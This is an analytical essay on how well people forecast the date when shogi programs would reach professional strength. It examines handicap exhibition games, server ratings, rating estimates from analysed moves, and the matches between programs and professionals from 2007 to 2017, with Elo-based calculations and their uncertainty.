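Habu and the other forecasters had few games between programs and professionals to use as evidence, and most of those were handicap games. In a handicap game the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, which stay out of the game. The handicap at which the two sides score equally is a rough measure of their difference in strength. The main handicaps, from large to small, are six pieces, four pieces, two pieces (the rook and the bishop), a rook, a bishop and a lance.

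From 2003 the winner of the yearly computer championship played an exhibition game against Kiyokazu Katsumata, the professional 5-dan who had reviewed the championship for years. He lost every year, and the organisers reduced the handicap each time. In 2006 they switched to games without a handicap against leading amateurs. The table also includes a game from October 2005 between YSS and Toshiyuki Moriuchi, then the Meijin.

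| Year | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Time for each side | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | IS Shogi | Katsumata, professional 5-dan | Rook and bishop | 25 minutes | Program |
| 2004 | YSS | Katsumata | Rook | 25 minutes | Program |
| 2005 | Gekisashi | Katsumata | Bishop | 25 minutes | Program |
| 2005 | YSS | Moriuchi, Meijin | Bishop | 30 seconds per move | Human |
| 2006 | Bonanza | Yukio Katō, amateur champion | None | 15 minutes, then 30 seconds per move | Human |
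| 2007 | YSS | Katō | None | 15 minutes, then 30 seconds per move | Human |
| 2008 | Tanase Shogi | Katō | None | 15 minutes, then 30 seconds per move | Program |
| 2008 | Gekisashi | Tōru Shimizugami, amateur champion | None | 15 minutes, then 30 seconds per move | Program |

### How Katsumata lost

The 2004 result was a surprise. Takizawa recalls that almost nobody had imagined a program beating a professional at a rook handicap. Student champions used to play professional champions at that handicap and won about a third of the games.

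Grimbergen (2005), in *The World Computer Shogi Championship 2005*, blames Katsumata's loss partly on a lack of concentration, because Katsumata was commenting on the game while playing it. Grimbergen wrote the program SPEAR and had twice been European shogi champion.

In 2005, by contrast, Katsumata was "dead serious" and set out to crush Gekisashi. He ran short of time in the endgame and overlooked a strong attack that he could have prevented, though Grimbergen says few humans would have found it. Grimbergen also thought the time control favoured the computer. Each side had 25 minutes for the whole game with no byoyomi, so a player who had spent most of that time on the opening had to play the mating race almost without thinking.

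Two months later the Japan Shogi Association arranged two more games in which Gekisashi received a bishop handicap. It lost to Akira Watanabe, the Ryūō, and beat Kazuki Kimura, his challenger. Including Moriuchi's win over YSS, programs won two and lost two of these four bishop-handicap games in 2005.

### One handicap step a year

The three games against Katsumata suggest a simple projection. If programs gained one handicap step a year, they would be ready for an even game with a professional in 2006, or in 2007 if the lance handicap counts as a step. This projection is a reconstruction. In 2004, Takizawa predicted only that a good program would beat a professional "in the near future".

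In 2013, a program beat an active professional in an even public game for the first time, and programs won the series overall, the Information Processing Society's magazine reported that September. Judged by that win, the projection was six or seven years too early.

Some of the delay was unrelated to playing strength, because from October 2005 professionals needed the association's permission to play programs in public. Takizawa believes that programs had already reached the strength of an average professional by 2010, which would reduce the error to three or four years. The error is unlikely to have been much smaller, because in his account of the 2007 championship Takizawa put the leading programs at dan level in the Shoreikai and said only that a program of professional strength within ten years would be no surprise.

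One even game took place before the restriction, in September 2005, when the program TACOS played Hashimoto, a strong young professional 5-dan, in public. According to Nagashima's research report for 2005, work on the opening helped TACOS reach a type of position that suited it. The program put Hashimoto in difficulty but did not win. Anyone who had just watched Katsumata lose three times could have taken this near miss as a sign that the projection was proving accurate.

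The projection's main fault is that the organisers set the pace of one step a year. They held one game a year and reduced the handicap after each win, so the series would have looked the same whether programs were improving quickly or had been strong enough for a bishop handicap all along. Suppose a program never improved and had a 90% chance against Katsumata with two pieces, 60% with a rook and 40% with a bishop. It would win all three games 22% of the time. To measure a yearly gain, the organisers would have needed many games each year at several handicaps, including some at which the program usually lost.

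Other evidence also suggests that the handicap shrank faster than the programs improved. At Matsubara's pace of one amateur dan every two years, the programs gained one dan between the 2003 and 2005 games, which seems too little to offset returning the rook to the professional. More likely, the two-piece handicap was already too generous in 2003.

### What a handicap is worth in rating points

Converting the steps into rating points would show whether they are equal. The closest thing to a published conversion is a pair of win rates in Takizawa's papers. Student champions won about a third of their games against professional champions at a rook handicap, and his later paper reports that top amateurs won about the same share against top professionals at a bishop handicap.

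By the Elo formula, a score of one third corresponds to a deficit of 120 points. Let *A* be the rating gap between top professionals and top amateurs in even games, and *B* the number of points that giving a bishop costs the professional. Then

*A* − *B* = 120

The win rate alone doesn't determine how many rating points the bishop was worth, because the gap between top amateurs and professionals is also unknown. As an illustration, the bishop would be worth 280 points if top amateurs were 400 points behind, and 480 if they were 600 behind. A program that was level with a professional at a bishop handicap and gained 100 points a year would then need roughly three to five years to become level without the handicap, but the projection allowed one or two.

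The rook works the same way. If *S* is the gap between professionals and student champions, and *R* the cost of giving a rook, then *S* − *R* is also 120. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

*R* − *B* = *S* − *A*

The right-hand side is the rating difference between top amateurs and student champions. If that difference was 150 points and programs gained 100 points a year, moving from a rook handicap to a bishop handicap took a year and a half, and moving from a bishop handicap to an even game took about two to three times as long. The last step was probably the longest, so a projection that allows one year for every step predicts professional strength too early.

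This evidence is too weak for a forecast. Takizawa gives both win rates as round fractions, without the number of games, the dates or the time controls. Even if one of them came from 30 games, the 95% range for the deficit would run from zero to about 250 points. The subtraction also depends on the professionals in the two sets of games being equally strong. And a handicap may not be worth the same number of points at every level, since a beginner is much less likely than a master to make use of a bishop advantage.

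Handicaps come in finer steps in Go, where the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, but steady progress there did not guarantee further progress either. O Meien, a Go professional, wrote in 2013 that programs had gained about one stone a year for almost a decade but had got no closer to the top players in the most recent year.

### Even games against the best amateurs

A forecaster can compare programs with amateurs directly, without knowing how much a bishop is worth. If both score a third against top professionals at the same handicap, both should be equally far behind in even games, provided that giving up a bishop weakens the professional as much against a program as against a human. In 2005 programs won one of their three bishop-handicap games against Watanabe, Kimura and Moriuchi, matching the top amateurs' earlier rate of one third. Taken at face value, this result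 puts the programs level with the top amateurs, but three games are compatible with a true score anywhere from 1% to 91%.

Games played without a handicap in the same period suggest that the programs were weaker than Katō and Shimizugami. Between June 2005 and May 2007, Gekisashi, Bonanza and YSS lost all six such games against the two players, including the exhibition games of 2006 and 2007. A program as strong as its opponents would lose six in a row only 1.6% of the time, but one 120 points weaker would do so 9% of the time, so the gap may not have been large.

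One explanation is that handicap games test different skills from even games. The professional Hideyuki Takano, who judged Gekisashi to be as strong as a prefectural representative in 2005, called the opening the greatest weakness of shogi programs. A program that starts a bishop ahead can make some poor opening moves and still reach the endgame with a good position, but the same moves could lose an even game against Katō. Handicap games may therefore have hidden this weakness, although luck, or two unusually strong amateurs, could also account for the difference.

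Programs did much better against less famous amateurs. In June 2005 Gekisashi entered the national Amateur Ryūō tournament as a guest and reached the last 16 in a field of 56. In February 2006 five programs played ten games against five strong amateurs and won seven. Depending on the opponent, the programs of 2006 could look stronger than strong amateurs or much weaker.

The two exhibition wins in 2008 were the first over amateurs of Katō's and Shimizugami's standing. Takizawa reports the losers' comments in *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)(5A)*. Katō said he had overlooked a bishop drop that attacked both his defending and his attacking pieces, and that he could not remember a program playing such a quiet but severe move before. Shimizugami admitted that he had expected to break through easily and had attacked too soon. He said the program played perfectly after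 that mistake.

Both players had a rematch in November, with 60 minutes each and then a minute per move. Gekisashi beat Shimizugami again, while Katō beat Tanase Shogi. Programs had now won three of four games against these two amateurs in 2008, after losing all six earlier games. They had probably improved, but a program still 120 points behind would have an 11% chance of winning at least three of four games.

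The amateur games are only weak evidence that more thinking time helps the human. At the event in February 2006 and a similar one in April 2010, the same programs and amateurs played one round at a longer time control and another at a shorter one, with the pairings changed. Programs won seven of the ten longer games and nine of the ten shorter ones. This is the expected direction, but a difference of two games could easily be luck. Even the longest of these games gave each player only an hour before byoyomi, compared with the five hours that the Meijin had in 2017. Katsumata lost under a time control that had no byoyomi.

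### Katsumata's estimates in 2004 and 2008

Katsumata gave his estimate of about amateur 5-dan after losing to YSS at a rook handicap at the 2004 championship. The result is reasonably consistent with the estimate. Student champions, presumably at least as strong as an ordinary amateur 5-dan, won a third of their games at that handicap against professional champions. Katsumata was not a champion and was busy commentating, so an amateur 5-dan may well have had a better than one in three chance against him. A single win would therefore not be a reason to raise the estimate.

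The estimate and the handicap series agree about strength in 2004 but lead to very different dates for professional level. Projecting amateur 5-dan forward at Matsubara's pace gave 2022, while counting handicap steps from the same championship gives 2006 or 2007. Programs reached that level between about 2010, by Takizawa's judgement, and 2013, when one first won. The projection was about nine years late or more, and the handicap count was at least three years early.

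Judges' dan estimates were also hard to compare. In 2005 Watanabe rated Gekisashi at amateur 6-dan or better. In 2008 Hoki, the author of Bonanza, rated shogi programs only a little above amateur 5-dan, although they had surely improved since 2005. Matsubara's pace would have taken them from 5-dan in 2004 to 7-dan by then. The judges were probably using the upper amateur ranks differently, and at Matsubara's pace a disagreement of one dan amounts to two years of progress.

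In 2008 Katsumata estimated that the best programs had reached the level of semi-finalists in a national amateur tournament. Takizawa explains that amateurs of this standard can sometimes enter professional events and occasionally win a game there. Shimizugami, however, warned that a program would struggle to get through a national tournament unless its opening play became less crude. Yasuaki Murayama, a professional 5-dan who had commentated on Katō's loss, said that professionals would have to play the programs next.

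## Internet server ratings and game analysis, 2007 to 2014

Murayama's advice was hard to follow because professionals still needed the association's permission. People who wanted to compare programs with professionals had to do so indirectly. They could let programs play humans on an Internet server that rated everyone in one pool, or measure how good each side's moves were and convert the result into a rating.

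### Programs on Shogi Club 24

Takatsu and colleagues put the average professional at about 3000 on the server Shogi Club 24, and the average lower-ranked professional at about 2800. Few programs had ratings there, because the server allowed only developers and their associates to use programs.

In *Computer beats amateur champion in 1 hour game*, Mark Schreiber (2008) asked the SHOGI-L mailing list how strong programs were after Gekisashi's second win over Shimizugami. The only program he could find on the server was YSS, an experimental version of which was rated 2744 in 2007 while running on a fast computer. Gergely Buglyo, a Hungarian amateur 2-dan, vaguely remembered reading on a Japanese forum that programs had passed 2800, but he didn't know which programs or their usernames. On 12 January 2009 Schreiber concluded that programs "should be near 2850 today", which would have put them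 among the server's top 75 players.

Schreiber gave no yearly gain, but these figures imply about 50 points a year, or 106 points in the two years from the start of 2007. If YSS earned its rating at the end of 2007 instead, the gain is nearly 100 points a year. The only measurement behind these estimates is one program's rating. The 2800 figure is an undated recollection, and Schreiber reached 2850 by assuming that programs had kept improving since they passed 2800, so the yearly gain partly reflects that assumption. A week earlier he had complained that there were "too few games against the computer to judge".

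The figures are still enough to project a date for parity. A straight line between the top human ratings of June 2004 and 2012 puts the best human account at about 3180 in January 2009, a gap of 330 points. If the top human rating then stayed fixed, programs gaining 50 points a year would close the gap in 2015. Matsubara's declaration gives the same year for programs catching up, but the match is a coincidence. If the top human rating had kept rising by 39 points a year, the gap would have closed by only 11 points a year and parity would have taken 30 years. Programs actually improved much faster than 50 points a year and passed the best humans on the server well before 2015.

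### Ponanza's rating in 2011

Schreiber (2011), in *Computer Ponanza gets highest rating on Shogi Club 24*, reported that Ponanza had reached 3211 on 14 May, which he believed to be the highest rating in the server's history. Six days later its rating had fallen to 3110, and it was in seventh place after 102 games. On 23 May five human players were rated above it.

Ponanza's 101-point drop in a week is within the range of luck. 102 games leave a standard error of about 34 points even against equal opponents, and Ponanza had to play mostly weaker ones, whose games are less informative. If all its opponents had been rated 2845, like one Schreiber mentions, the standard error would have been about 45 points. The peak of a fluctuating rating also tends to reflect good luck, so 3110 is the safer figure.

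Ponanza was probably not the strongest program either. It had just finished fifth in the computer championship, and Schreiber noted that second-placed Bonanza was rated 139 points higher on floodgate, a server for programs. Still, 3110 is 260 points above his January 2009 estimate, a gain of about 111 points a year.

Schreiber asked whether the computer had reached "high professional level", but nobody in the discussion calculated a parity date. In June he wrote that even the strongest professionals would lose in the near future and that people disagreed only about whether it would take five years or ten, which meant 2016 or 2021. The earlier year falls between the two candidate dates for the defeat of the top professionals.

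According to Yamashita, Ponanza had reached a rating of 3453 by 2013, 141 points above the human record of the year before. Programs therefore drew level with the best humans on the server in about 2012. From YSS in 2007 to Ponanza in 2013, the best program's known rating rose by 709 points, or about 118 a year. If the whole scale drifted upwards by 39 points a year, the real gain was closer to 80 points a year.

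### Quick games and slow games

Buglyo attributed Ponanza's rating to quick games. In most of its games, each player had one minute and then 30 seconds per move, and he expected programs to be much weaker with more time. Schreiber found a 100-move win in the records that had lasted 61 minutes, longer than the 52 minutes possible at that time control. Buglyo agreed that this game must have been slower, but said the others he had looked at were mostly quick.

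Quick games favour programs because humans run out of time to check their moves. In Yamashita's sample, eight leading professionals overlooked a forced mate 3.2 times per 100 title games and 9.1 times per 100 games in the fast NHK Cup. A program can find a short mate in a fraction of a second. Buglyo recalled a blog post in which Akira Watanabe admitted losing some short games to Bonanza.

After Yonenaga's losses to Bonkras, Larry Kaufman, a chess grandmaster and chess programmer who also plays shogi, gave the clearest estimate of the effect of time controls. In pichy's forum thread *How would you compare the best Shogi program to normal chess*, he suggested that a program could perhaps already beat Habu or Watanabe in a match at 30 minutes a side, but he thought it would lose badly at nine hours a side, the time control for the Meijin title.

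If the gap between programs and professionals depends on thinking time, each time control has its own parity date. The next table converts Kaufman's estimate into parity dates. The calculation is based on the assumptions that programs were level with the top professionals at 30 minutes at the start of 2012, that "lose badly" meant an expected score of 10%, and that each doubling of the time added the same number of points to the gap. All the figures are illustrative.

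| Time for each side | Gap in points, start of 2012 | Parity at 100 points a year | Parity at 50 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0 | 2012 | 2012 |
| 1 hour | 92 | late 2012 | late 2013 |
| 2 hours | 183 | late 2013 | late 2015 |
| 5 hours | 304 | early 2015 | early 2018 |
| 9 hours | 382 | late 2015 | mid-2019 |

In 2012, the claim that programs had caught up and the claim that they needed four more years could therefore both be right.

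Uri Blass, another participant in the thread, doubted that nine hours would help a human more than two hours would. He argued that computers do not get tired and never forget what they have calculated. Kaufman replied that nine-hour shogi title games are played over two days with an adjournment, so fatigue matters less than one might think. In chess, however, he wrote that the best players would get only an occasional draw against the top programs even with nine hours over two days.

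The few measurements available suggest a smaller effect than Kaufman's. The largest loss Yamashita measured for professionals in fast games was 255 points, and programs also lose strength when they have less time. In June 2014 the program NineDayFever was rated 137 points above gpsfish in games of 15 minutes a side, but Yamashita considered gpsfish's six-hour games better than NineDayFever's 15-minute games. If he was right, the extra time added more than 137 points to gpsfish's strength. Subtracting that from the professionals' 255 points means the gap between professionals and programs would change by less than 120 points, or little more than a year's progress. The comparison is rough because Yamashita gave no measurement to support his judgement about gpsfish.

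The effect may be larger at the server's usual speed. The account dcsyhi, which held the top rating in 2004, was rumoured to be Habu, but its moves were about 400 points worse than Habu's in tournament games. Yamashita suggests that either the player was someone else or playing at 30 seconds a move made that much difference.

### How floodgate's ratings connect to human ratings

Floodgate offered far more games than Shogi Club 24, but hardly any human players. *自動対戦サーバ「Floodgate」* ("The automatic game server Floodgate"), by its operators 森脇 (Moriwaki) and 金子 (Kaneko), describes the server, which opened in February 2008. Every half hour it pairs the connected programs, giving each side 15 minutes and no byoyomi. Programs played 100,664 games there in the 17 months to July 2009. The operators fit Elo ratings to the results, halving each result's weight every 60 days. They hold one program,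 gps_normal, at 2150 and always run it on the same machine. This makes Floodgate well suited to measuring a yearly gain, because new programs play against an opponent of constant strength.

The gap between programs and humans is harder to measure. Moriwaki and Kaneko welcomed human players on floodgate but treated them as exceptions, so its scale needs an outside link to human ratings. The program YSS provides that link. Yamashita, who wrote YSS, says the floodgate scale matches the program's 2007 rating on Shogi Club 24. Any error in that rating shifts every program on floodgate by the same amount relative to humans.

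The rating given for YSS also varies between sources. Fujita and Takeuchi (2024), in *Differences of Feature or Mean value loss between AI and Humans*, convert floodgate ratings from 2017 by treating YSS as equivalent to 2300 on Shogi Club 24. That is 444 points below its 2007 rating, presumably because they were using a different version or a slower computer. At 100 points a year, confusing the two ratings would move a parity date by more than four years.

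### Rating players by their moves

Analysing moves makes it possible to compare players who have no common opponents. Yamashita collected 6,470 games, with about 240,000 positions, and had the program Bonanza search 11 moves ahead from each position. When a player chose a different move from Bonanza's and the evaluation fell, he counted the fall as the size of the mistake. He ignored the first 40 moves, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side was already clearly winning. The "average bad move" *b* is the total of these falls divided by the number of moves examined.

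To convert *b* into a rating, he ran the same analysis on games from Shogi Club 24 played in 2003 and 2004 between players of similar rating, from about 300 up to about 2700. A straight line fitted the averages well:

rating = 4620 − 3148 × *b*

Among the strongest players, small differences in *b* correspond to large differences in rating. Habu's rating over all his title games in the sample was 3246 and Yasuharu Ōyama's was 3028, which correspond to average mistakes of about 0.44 and 0.51. Capturing a pawn changes Bonanza's evaluation by 1.74, so the 218-point gap corresponds to a difference of about 4% of a pawn capture per move. The better-known figure of 227 points compares only the two players' best periods.

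Yamashita concluded that about 20 games are enough to estimate any player's strength. Baba and Ito, in *Shogi Player's Rating Estimation Method using Fewer Game Records*, also arrived at about 20 games, using a different program and server. They needed about 50 close positions to estimate a player's rating to within 100 points, and an ordinary game contained only two or three. When they had people play a program designed to keep the game close, four games were enough for a typical error of about 150 points.

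An error of 100 points is large for a forecast, and Yamashita's results suggest that the error can be larger. Habu's rating, based on about 22 games a year, changed by an average of 99 points from one year to the next. Ōyama's, based on about 16 games a year, changed by an average of 242. If their true strength was steady, the standard errors for a single year were about 90 and 215 points. Counting wins and losses in 20 games against equal opponents gives a standard error of about 78 points. The analysis is therefore no more precise than ordinary results from the same number of games, but it can compare players who never met.

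### Judging players stronger than the program

Bonanza, looking 11 moves ahead, was much weaker than the professionals whose games it analyzed. Yamashita estimated its rating at about 2700 by extrapolating from floodgate games at shallower depths. He then tested whether a weak program can rank stronger players. Looking two moves ahead, Bonanza had a floodgate rating of 1211, and its analysis separated players up to about 1800. Looking six moves ahead, it had a rating of 2009 and separated players up to 2700, the strongest group he had. Since the analysis worked up to 600 or 700 points above the program's rating, he expected the 11-move version to work up to about 3400. That range would include Habu, but Yamashita had no games between players with known ratings above 2700 to check it.

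He also repeated the analysis with GPSFish, which was 99 points stronger than Bonanza in a match of 500 games.

| Player | Rating from Bonanza's analysis | Rating from GPSFish's analysis | Floodgate rating (15 minutes a side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habu, title games | 3246 | 3347 | |
| Watanabe, title games | 2939 | 3214 | |
| Moriuchi, title games | 3005 | 3151 | |
| Ōyama, title games | 3028 | 2979 | |
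| NineDayFever, 15 minutes | 3793 | 3813 | 3316 |
| gpsfish, 6 hours | 3320 | 3820 | 3179 |

Both programs rank Habu first among the professionals, but their ratings for Watanabe differ by 275 points. Using a different program to judge the moves could therefore shift the projected date when computers match Watanabe by almost three years.

The results for programs are worse. NineDayFever scores almost 500 points above its floodgate rating, and Yamashita thought the figures for both programs were too high. A program's mistakes look smaller if the judging program evaluates positions in a similar way. In the extreme case, Bonanza would find no mistakes in its own games, and the formula would give it a rating of 4620, about 1,900 points above its estimated strength. This bias may explain why gpsfish scores 500 points higher when GPSFish is the judge.

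Programs also make different mistakes from humans. Fujita and Takeuchi compared programs and humans rated 2200 to 2400. The programs' average loss per move was slightly larger than the humans' in the opening, but 14% smaller in the middlegame, 19% smaller in the endgame and 17% smaller overall, at supposedly equal strength. If the 17% difference held at NineDayFever's level, a formula fitted to human games would overrate the program by about 220 points, nearly half of the excess. An error in the conversion through YSS could explain part of the 17%, but not why programs did worse in the opening.

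Even among programs, the size of mistakes can be a poor guide to strength. In *Blunder Based on Game Records of Floodgate and Relationship to Ratings*, 竹内 (Takeuchi) adapted Yamashita's measures to floodgate games by using the competing programs' own recorded evaluations. The measures hardly correlated with the programs' ratings until Takeuchi loosened the conditions on the positions and changed the calculation.

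The move a program rates highest may not be the best practical choice for a human. In an example from Takatsu and colleagues, a player can choose between a lead of 1,500 evaluation points that requires finding the best move every time and a lead of 1,000 that is easy to hold. A sensible human may take the smaller lead, and the program will count it as a mistake. A player who is losing may also choose an inferior move because it sets the opponent harder problems. Their measure of a player's average mistake also depends on the program used. For one of Fujii's games in July 2017, it was 91 with Gikou and 625 with Bonanza.

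### Placing Habu on the server's scale

Ratings calculated from professionals' results avoid these problems but have others. According to Takatsu and colleagues, the unofficial websites that publish them differ mainly in when they start counting. The sites give every newcomer 1500 points. A win over an equal opponent adds only 8 points, and a professional plays about 30 games a year, so a fast improver's rating lags behind their strength. Fujii had reached about 1800 by June 2018. A player of that strength would have had a 0.06% chance of winning all of Fujii's first 29 games, compared with 22% for a player rated 2100. The starting value hardly matters for a veteran like Habu. The oldest of the websites rated him 1995 in June 2014, and its average for professionals was 1561 in April 2018.

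Yamashita connected ratings of this kind to Shogi Club 24 using Whole-History Rating, which estimates a player's strength over time from all results at once. He compared the former Meijin Hifumi Katō's rating with an analysis of 1,455 games he played. Adding 1,399 points to Katō's rating made the two curves almost coincide from 1970 onwards. The same shift raises Habu's June 2014 rating from 2060 to 3459. The table compares the resulting gaps between these ratings and NineDayFever's and projects them at 100 points a year. The leads and dates are reconstructions.

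| Source of Habu's rating | Habu | Source of NineDayFever's rating | NineDayFever | Program's lead | Parity date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonanza's analysis | 3246 | Bonanza's analysis | 3793 | +547 | start of 2009 |
| Bonanza's analysis | 3246 | Floodgate | 3316 | +70 | autumn 2013 |
| GPSFish's analysis | 3347 | Floodgate | 3316 | −31 | autumn 2014 |
| Results, shifted by 1,399 | 3459 | Floodgate | 3316 | −143 | late 2015 |

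The date of 2009 is not credible, because programs had only just begun to beat the best amateurs in 2008. The other three dates are within about a year and a half of February 2015. They probably share an error, because Yamashita's formula uses server ratings from 2003 and 2004, while floodgate's link to the server dates from 2007. If the server's scale rose by 39 points a year in between, the program's lead is more than 100 points too large and all three dates are more than a year too early. But NineDayFever had only 15 minutes for its games, and it would have played better with the hours that Habu had in title matches.

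## Matches against professionals, 2007 to 2017

Server ratings and move analysis put the parity date at about 2013 to 2015, with large errors. Games between programs and professionals at long time controls are a more direct test, but they were rare. From October 2005 to March 2013, only one active professional, not counting women's professionals, played a program in public without a handicap. Over the next four years, programs played 19 such games in organised series, the last two against the reigning Meijin.

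### The association's restriction of 2005

*Recent computer progress in Shogi*, a thread on a Go forum, quotes an encyclopedia entry that dates the Japan Shogi Association's restriction to 14 October 2005. That was weeks after the program TACOS put Hashimoto in difficulty. Matsubara thinks the association had realised that programs would soon be a match for its members. The restriction allowed exceptions, and nine days later Moriuchi had permission to play YSS at a bishop handicap.

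Somebody had to negotiate each game against a professional, and usually pay for it, because professionals play for a living. Daiwa Securities sponsored the 2007 game. The Information Processing Society of Japan looked for a sponsor for another game until December 2009. Its vice-president, Nakashima, then agreed with the president of the Japan Shogi Association, Kunio Yonenaga, to hold a game the following autumn without a sponsor.

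The lack of data from those seven years is especially harmful to projections of a parity date, because programs went from strong amateur to professional level in that time. By the Elo formula, estimating a rating difference to within 100 points with 95% confidence takes about 46 games between equal opponents. A single game gives almost no information, since even a program 500 points stronger than its opponent loses about one game in 19. Measuring a yearly gain against professionals would have required at least two such sets of games, some years apart.

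### Watanabe, Shimizu and Yonenaga

Akira Watanabe played Bonanza on 21 March 2007, with two hours for each side. Kaneko and Tanaka (2013), in *多数の計算機を活用したゲーム木探索技術の進歩* ("Progress in game-tree search using many computers"), recall that people had expected Bonanza to struggle. But the game was close until the program missed a danger in the endgame. Watanabe said afterwards that he could have lost if Bonanza had defended before attacking.

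The game does not show how far the best program was behind him. Bonanza had won the 2006 championship, but it finished fourth in the championship held two months after the game, according to Hoki's slides.

The next permitted game was between Ichiyo Shimizu and Akara 2010, on 11 October 2010. Each side had three hours, then a minute per move. Akara combined four programs that voted on each move. Some people had thought it unfair that Deep Blue's team told Kasparov nothing about its machine, so Matsubara's committee gave Shimizu copies of all four programs to practise against. The committee also studied her past games and chose an opening likely to produce a sharp fight, because programs were weaker in slow manoeuvring.

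According to Matsubara, the middlegame was about even until Akara made a surprising move. Shimizu thought for a long time about her reply, had to play the endgame at a minute per move, and made a mistake. Professionals thought she was level or ahead until then, while Akara's evaluation had the program ahead throughout.

Matsubara's private estimate that Akara had a 75% chance of winning puts it roughly 191 points above Shimizu. In Yamashita's ratings for June 2014, Shimizu was 697 points below Habu, so Akara would have been about 500 points below him. That is a little weaker than an average professional, who was some 430 points below Habu on the oldest of the unofficial rating websites. The figure rests on one man's guess, and Shimizu may have been stronger in 2010 than in 2014, but it is one of the few estimates of the gap between the ICGA's and the Denou-sen.

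Yonenaga himself was the next opponent. He had watched Bonkras win the championship in May 2011 and offered to play it on even terms. According to Takizawa, he prepared thoroughly. Bonkras's programmer lent him a computer with the program installed, and he played many practice games, one of them in public. Bonanza's author told him that programs derived from Bonanza behaved strangely if the second player opened by moving the king diagonally forward.

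Yonenaga used the tip against Bonkras on 14 January 2012, with three hours for each side. He seemed to hold the program back for a while, but he lost. He was 68, had retired, and had last held the Meijin title in the early 1990s, so he had no current rating to compare with the program's. Right after the game, he announced that the association would send five professionals against the five leading programs.

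### Five against five

The five professionals who played in 2013 ranged from two 4-dans in the lowest ranking class to Hiroyuki Miura, who was ranked second in class A. Kōru Abe won the first game. Ponanza then beat Shin'ichi Satō, Tsutsukana beat Kōhei Funae, and Yasuaki Tsukada drew with Puella Alpha. GPS Shogi beat Miura on 20 April, giving the programs a 3–1 win with one draw. *Pro shogi players defeated by computer programs* (The Japan Times, 2013) reported that the result stunned the shogi world.

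Kaneko and Tanaka, who helped write GPS Shogi, call Miura's loss the first by a class A player to a program. Professionals told them that Miura had made no decisive mistake and that the program had gradually outplayed him with slightly better moves. The margin was narrow. In the program's logs, the evaluation was close to zero around move 40, when the program started its attack, and in many later positions its second-best move would have left Miura ahead.

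A score of 3½ out of 5 may slightly understate the programs' strength. Puella Alpha was winning against Tsukada until both kings crossed into enemy territory, a rare kind of position that programs handled badly. On the other hand, GPS Shogi ran on several hundred computers, far more than the other four programs had.

The rules for 2014 were stricter for the programs. Each had to run on one ordinary computer, and programmers could change nothing after a qualifying tournament in November 2013. The professionals could practise against the finished programs until their games in March and April. Each side had five hours, and the programs still won 4–1. The only professional to win was Masayuki Toyoshima, ranked second among all professionals in Yamashita's ratings that June, who beat YSS. Habu told a newspaper that the machines had looked "extraordinarily strong". In June Takizawa judged programs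 to be close to the level of the top professionals.

The next year the professionals won 3–2. Shintarō Saitō, Takuya Nagase and Chikara Akutsu beat Apery, Selene and AWAKE, while YaneuraOu and Ponanza won their games.

Two of those three wins involved faults that the professionals knew about beforehand. Nagase gave check by moving a bishop without promoting it, which players hardly ever do. Selene was not programmed to handle that case, so it ignored the check and lost by making an illegal move. Akutsu lured AWAKE into dropping a bishop where it would be trapped, and the programmer resigned after only 21 moves.

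That April, George (2015) predicted in *Human Shogi players still stronger than computer* that a program would need a few more years to beat the best player. H. G. Muller replied that programs had won the year before, and that there had been too few games to tell which side was stronger. Another participant thought the gap might narrow "in the next decade".

### Ponanza's last four games

From 2016, one program played one professional each year. Takayuki Yamasaki, the winner of the new Eiō tournament, which did not yet count as a major title, played two games against Ponanza in April and May 2016. Each game lasted two days, with eight hours for each side, and Ponanza won both. The last two games of the series were on 1 April and 20 May 2017, with five hours for each side. Ponanza won both against the next Eiō, Amahiko Satō, who was also the Meijin.

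The two-day games matter because Kaufman and others had expected the best humans to hold out in long games. Yamasaki lost even with eight hours to think, though he was a weaker player than Habu or Watanabe.

Ponanza's two wins against the Meijin in 2017 are weak statistical evidence, because a program exactly as strong as the Meijin would win both games 25% of the time. Its full record is more convincing. Ponanza also won its game in each of the three earlier series, and Takizawa's list of the main games gives it seven wins and no losses in total. A program equal to its opponents would win all seven less than 1% of the time, and the 95% range for Ponanza's lead over them starts at about 60 points. However, those games were against five different professionals, and Ponanza improved considerably over the four years.

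### Converting the scores into rating points

The table converts the scores of the three team series into rating differences. The last column allows for the strength of the opponents.

| Series | Programs' score | Rating difference | 95% range | Difference from Habu, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 3½ out of 5 (70%) | +147 | −230 to +655 | −63 |
| 2014 | 4 out of 5 (80%) | +241 | −160 to +915 | +51 |
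| 2015 | 2 out of 5 (40%) | −70 | −500 to +305 | −280 |
| All three | 9½ out of 15 (63%) | +95 | −105 to +315 | −109 |

The result of a five-game match leaves an uncertainty range of 800 rating points or more, equal to at least eight years of progress at 100 points a year. The apparent drop of 311 points between 2014 and 2015 is therefore not evidence that programs got worse. A side with a true expected score of 63% would win two or fewer of five games about a quarter of the time.

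The adjustment for opponents is large because the very best professionals hardly took part. Kosaku lists Watanabe, Moriuchi, Habu, Masataka Gōda and Yasumitsu Satō as the holders of the seven major titles in the 2011 season. None of them appears among the programs' opponents from 2012 to 2017.

Of the fifteen professionals in the team series, only Toyoshima, who was 112 points below Habu, was in the top ten of Yamashita's ratings for June 2014. The tenth-ranked player was 210 points below Habu, so the other fourteen were at least that far behind, if the 2014 ratings are a fair guide to 2013 and 2015. The last column is the programs' lead over their opponents minus the opponents' average deficit to Habu. These figures are upper limits, since several opponents were probably much weaker than the tenth-ranked player. For example, if the average opponent in 2013 was rated 1650, that year's programs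 were 186 points behind Habu.

Another adjustment favours the programs. A parity date refers to the best program, but five different programs played in each series. Ponanza won all three of its games in those years, while the others scored 6½ out of 12, or 54%. The sample is tiny, but Ponanza also won all seven of its games in the 2015 championship final, so the best program was probably much stronger than the average entrant. A lead of 100 points over the average would cancel nearly all of the 109-point deficit.

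The other adjustment is for practice against a frozen program, one that nobody may change. Such a program can fall into the same trap again, where a human would avoid it the next time. Before the 2013 match, the organisers offered a million yen to anyone who could beat an older version of GPS Shogi. Strong amateurs soon found weaknesses in its opening play, partly because it tended to repeat its moves, but here the programmers could still retrain it.

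Suppose programs would normally score 80%, but in one game out of five the professional has found a trap that always wins. The programs' score falls to 64%, and their apparent lead falls from 241 rating points to 100. Leaving out Nagase's and Akutsu's wins gives the programs two wins out of three in 2015. That overcorrects, because the two professionals might have won anyway and because the ability to exploit a weakness is part of playing strength.

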